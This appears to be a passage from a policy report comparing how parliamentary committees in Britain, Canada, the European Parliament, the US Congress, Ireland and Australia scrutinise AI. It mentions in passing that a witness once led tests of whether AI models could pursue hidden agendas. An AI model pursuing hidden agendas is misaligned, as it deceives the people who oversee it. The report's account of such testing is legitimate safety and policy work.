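The government's reply was due in mid-November, but none seems to have appeared by early December. Ministers have until January to answer the business committee, which named ten gaps in Britain's AI safety rules. The two committees took different evidence, and both found voluntary arrangements and existing law inadequate. That makes their conclusion harder to dismiss, but the government can still point out that the committees want different laws.

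### When a department disappears

Most House of Commons committees shadow a government department, so a prime minister who reorganises the departments also disrupts the committees. This happened to AI oversight in July 2026, when the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and split its work among three other departments.

Chi Onwurah, who chaired the committee for the abolished department, warned that other departments might lack the capacity to give technology enough attention (Trendall, 2026, *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns*). She also wrote to ministers because the press had reported where some teams would go before ministers had confirmed it (Markson, 2026, *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup*). Three cabinet ministers followed with a letter on 8 September. Between those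 two letters, she wrote to the minister for AI about AI safety and the governance of ARIA, the government's agency for high-risk research (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, 2026, *Correspondence from Chair to Minister for Artificial Intelligence*).

The Commons then reorganised its committees. The business committee took on innovation and science and now scrutinises the enlarged business department. Onwurah's committee became the Science and Technology Committee, and its official remit shrank to the Government Office for Science, a small body that advises ministers (Research Agenda's *Science committee to go back to its old remit* (2026)). That week it questioned six outside experts on what the break-up would mean, including for AI policy (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Machinery of government changes* (2026)).

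A committee with a narrow remit can still scrutinise AI policy. The same committee's remit was equally narrow in October 2022, when it began the inquiry into AI governance that later cast doubt on Britain's approach. The Hansard Society, a charity that studies parliament, notes that when the Commons converts a committee in this way, the chair and members stay in place. The committee therefore keeps their knowledge, but no secretary of state clearly answers to Onwurah's committee any longer.

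In June 2009, after another merger of British government departments, the House of Commons Innovation, Universities, Science and Skills Committee warned in *Scrutiny of science and technology policy* (2009) that the scrutiny of science was at risk, and called for a separate science committee. The Commons created one that autumn. A committee set up to follow AI, whichever department is responsible for it, would avoid this problem. This is probably the best argument from British experience for Australia's proposal, since Australian prime ministers also rearrange departments often.

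The same disruption has hampered scrutiny of technological sovereignty. A parliamentary committee warned of losing access to American models in the same month that Burnham abolished the department best placed to act on the warning.

### Lord Holmes's bill and an hour in the Lords

Lord Holmes has tried to legislate without waiting for the government. His Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill would create the AI Authority, make businesses that use AI appoint a responsible officer, and make developers record whose work they used for training. The House of Lords passed the first version in May 2024, but it lapsed weeks later when the prime minister called an election. He reintroduced it in March 2025, and it had not become law when the session ended in spring 2026.

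On 4 June 2026 Holmes secured a one-hour debate on whether Britain needed such a law. According to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament, he had eight minutes to speak and most others had about two. Baroness Harding complained that the subject needed more than "two-minute soundbites". She wanted a commission like the one that studied human embryology in the 1980s. Lord McNally proposed a temporary committee of both houses to take evidence on a draft AI bill, like the one he sat on for the Communications Act 2003. Lord Tarassenko wanted to make the AI Security Institute a statutory body because a future government could otherwise close it overnight.

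Near the end of the Lords debate, Lord Harper asked the minister, Baroness Lloyd, why the government had dropped its 2024 promise to legislate. She answered that AI has many uses and that existing regulators understand their own sectors. This explains why a government might regulate uses of AI, but not why it had given up on the binding rules it had promised for developers of the most powerful models. The debate was over within minutes, whereas a committee could have asked for the advice behind the change and called her back.

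The debate also covered both meanings of sovereignty, national capability and legal authority. Baroness Uddin asked whether stronger national AI capability was a priority, and what would keep valuable public data, such as health records, subject to British law. Lloyd answered the first question by mentioning a fund for British AI companies and special zones for AI infrastructure, but did not answer the second.

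### Two Canadian studies

Two committees of Canada's House of Commons were studying AI at the same time in early 2026. The ethics committee, which also covers privacy, was examining the challenges of AI and how to regulate it. The industry committee opened a study on 9 March at the suggestion of the Bloc Québécois, an opposition party.

The witness lists show the overlap. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who runs the non-profit AI Governance and Safety Canada, appeared before the ethics committee on 26 January and was the first witness before the industry committee six weeks later. In January he wanted the government to make AI a top priority, lead international talks, strengthen the country's defences and consult the public (Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics' *Evidence* (2026)). In March he also called for an immediate moratorium on the newest AI agents, because their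 abilities had jumped since December (Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence* (2026)). The second appearance was therefore useful, but the members who heard his updated advice had not questioned him in January.

At the March meeting Gabriel Ste-Marie, a Bloc member, complained that committees study AI and publish a report, and then "things carry on". He suggested a special committee to follow AI developments as they happen. Tessari L'Allié said "absolutely". David Duvenaud, a computer scientist, had led a team at Anthropic that tested whether its models could pursue hidden agendas. He called such a committee "table stakes", or a bare minimum, and was not sure it would change much, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #27 for Industry and Technology*.

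Duvenaud's doubt is reasonable for any country without a frontier developer. He pointed out that all the important laboratories were in the United States, and thought Canada's best chance was a coalition of middle-sized countries. A committee could press the government to join such a coalition, but could not take its place.

The meeting also showed how little time a busy committee has. Each witness had five minutes for opening remarks. Members lost their final round of questions because the meeting started late and they needed the last few minutes to finish a report on the defence industry.

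### The European Parliament

The European Parliament has tried both a temporary committee and a smaller group with a continuing role. Its Special Committee on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age worked from 2020 to 2022 and could only make recommendations. When the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, the bill went to the permanent committees on the internal market and on civil liberties. The special committee's chair, Dragoș Tudorache, then became one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators on the act, so at least some of what the special committee had learned influenced the law.

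Those two permanent committees formed a joint working group in 2024 to monitor how the Commission and member states carry out the act. Brando Benifei, the other lead negotiator, became one of its chairs. Members who wrote a law know which compromises they made and can recognise when officials reinterpret one, but they may also be slow to admit that the law was a mistake.

The working group is small and meets mostly in private. It can question the Commission's AI Office but has no power to summon a developer or see a model, so its influence depends on its parent committees, which vote on amendments. Those committees had a chance to shape the law in 2026, when the EU delayed some of the AI Act's duties and banned AI tools that produce sexual images of people without their consent. It is unclear how much the working group contributed to those changes.

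### The US Congress

Congress has more power over frontier developers than any other legislature, but perhaps the least settled way of using it. Committees on commerce, science, the judiciary, the armed forces and intelligence all claim jurisdiction over part of the subject. In February 2024 the House of Representatives tried to coordinate this work by creating a task force of 24 members, half from each party. The task force, whose two chairs both had degrees in computing, published 89 recommendations in December and dissolved when that Congress ended a few weeks later.

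The task force could not write bills, and it had already disbanded when the House Energy and Commerce Committee put a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws into a large budget bill in 2025. The House passed the bill, but the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. This was one of the most important decisions Congress had made about AI, because the ban would have blocked laws like California's SB 53.

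American committees can force the head of a frontier developer to appear, which no Australian committee can do. Refusing a congressional subpoena is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison. The Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, so the threat is stronger when the administration agrees with the committee. Executives usually appear voluntarily, partly because they know they could be compelled. An Australian committee could use the testimony and documents that Congress makes public, and could ask members of Congress to put a question on its behalf.

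When a new Congress opens in January 2027, the majority party in each house will choose the committee chairs, who largely decide which hearings to hold and when to issue subpoenas. The House adopts new rules at the start of each Congress and could create a select committee on AI then. In January 2023 it took only a week to create one on competition with China, which has since investigated the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Members may not do the same for AI, because the existing chairs would have to give up some of their jurisdiction.

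### One committee or several?

There is very little evidence on which arrangement works better. The Irish committee is about eighteen months old, the British reports of autumn 2026 have not yet received responses, and nobody seems to have measured how many AI recommendations became law in any of these places. The comparison can therefore show how each arrangement works, but not how much difference it makes.

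How quickly committees report has depended more on the size of the question than on the type of committee. Ireland's committee took about six months from its first hearing to its first report, and the British human rights committee took fourteen months from the launch of its inquiry. But the British business committee, which also oversees a whole department, reported on 18 November, the month after its hearing with AI companies. The main advantage of a dedicated committee is that it has no other business to schedule around, which would help most after an incident.

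Expertise depends on individual people, who move to other roles. The Irish committee changed its chair after about a year, and the American task force lost its role. An existing committee can hire an adviser, as the human rights committee did. It can also contribute expertise that AI specialists lack, such as in discrimination law.

A dedicated committee reduces duplication only if other committees stop covering the subject. In Ireland, other committees continued to cover it, and campaigners had to argue for an independent office twice. Some duplication is worthwhile because a second committee may notice what the first has missed. Sharing transcripts and holding joint hearings would remove much of the wasted effort.

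The clearest pattern concerns legislation. Bodies that specialise in AI have mostly not been the ones that handle the bills.

| Parliament | Body specialising in AI | Who handled the main AI bill |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland | Joint committee, since 2025 | Enterprise committee, before publication |
| Britain | None | No government bill so far |
| Canada | None | Industry committee; the bill died in January 2025 |
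| European Parliament | Special committee, 2020–22; working group, since 2024 | Internal market and civil liberties committees |
| US House | Task force, 2024 | Several committees, led on the state-law ban by Energy and Commerce |
| Australia | Joint select committee, August to November 2026 | Not yet decided |

Governments have some good reasons to send AI bills to an enterprise or industry committee. Such a committee knows the department that drafted the bill and the businesses that must comply with it. It may also be friendlier to both. In Australia, sending the 2027 bill to an industry committee would give the members who questioned OpenAI about the Medicare breach no formal role in writing the resulting law. The houses could avoid this by referring the bill to a new AI committee and inviting a few members of the industry committee to join its hearings.
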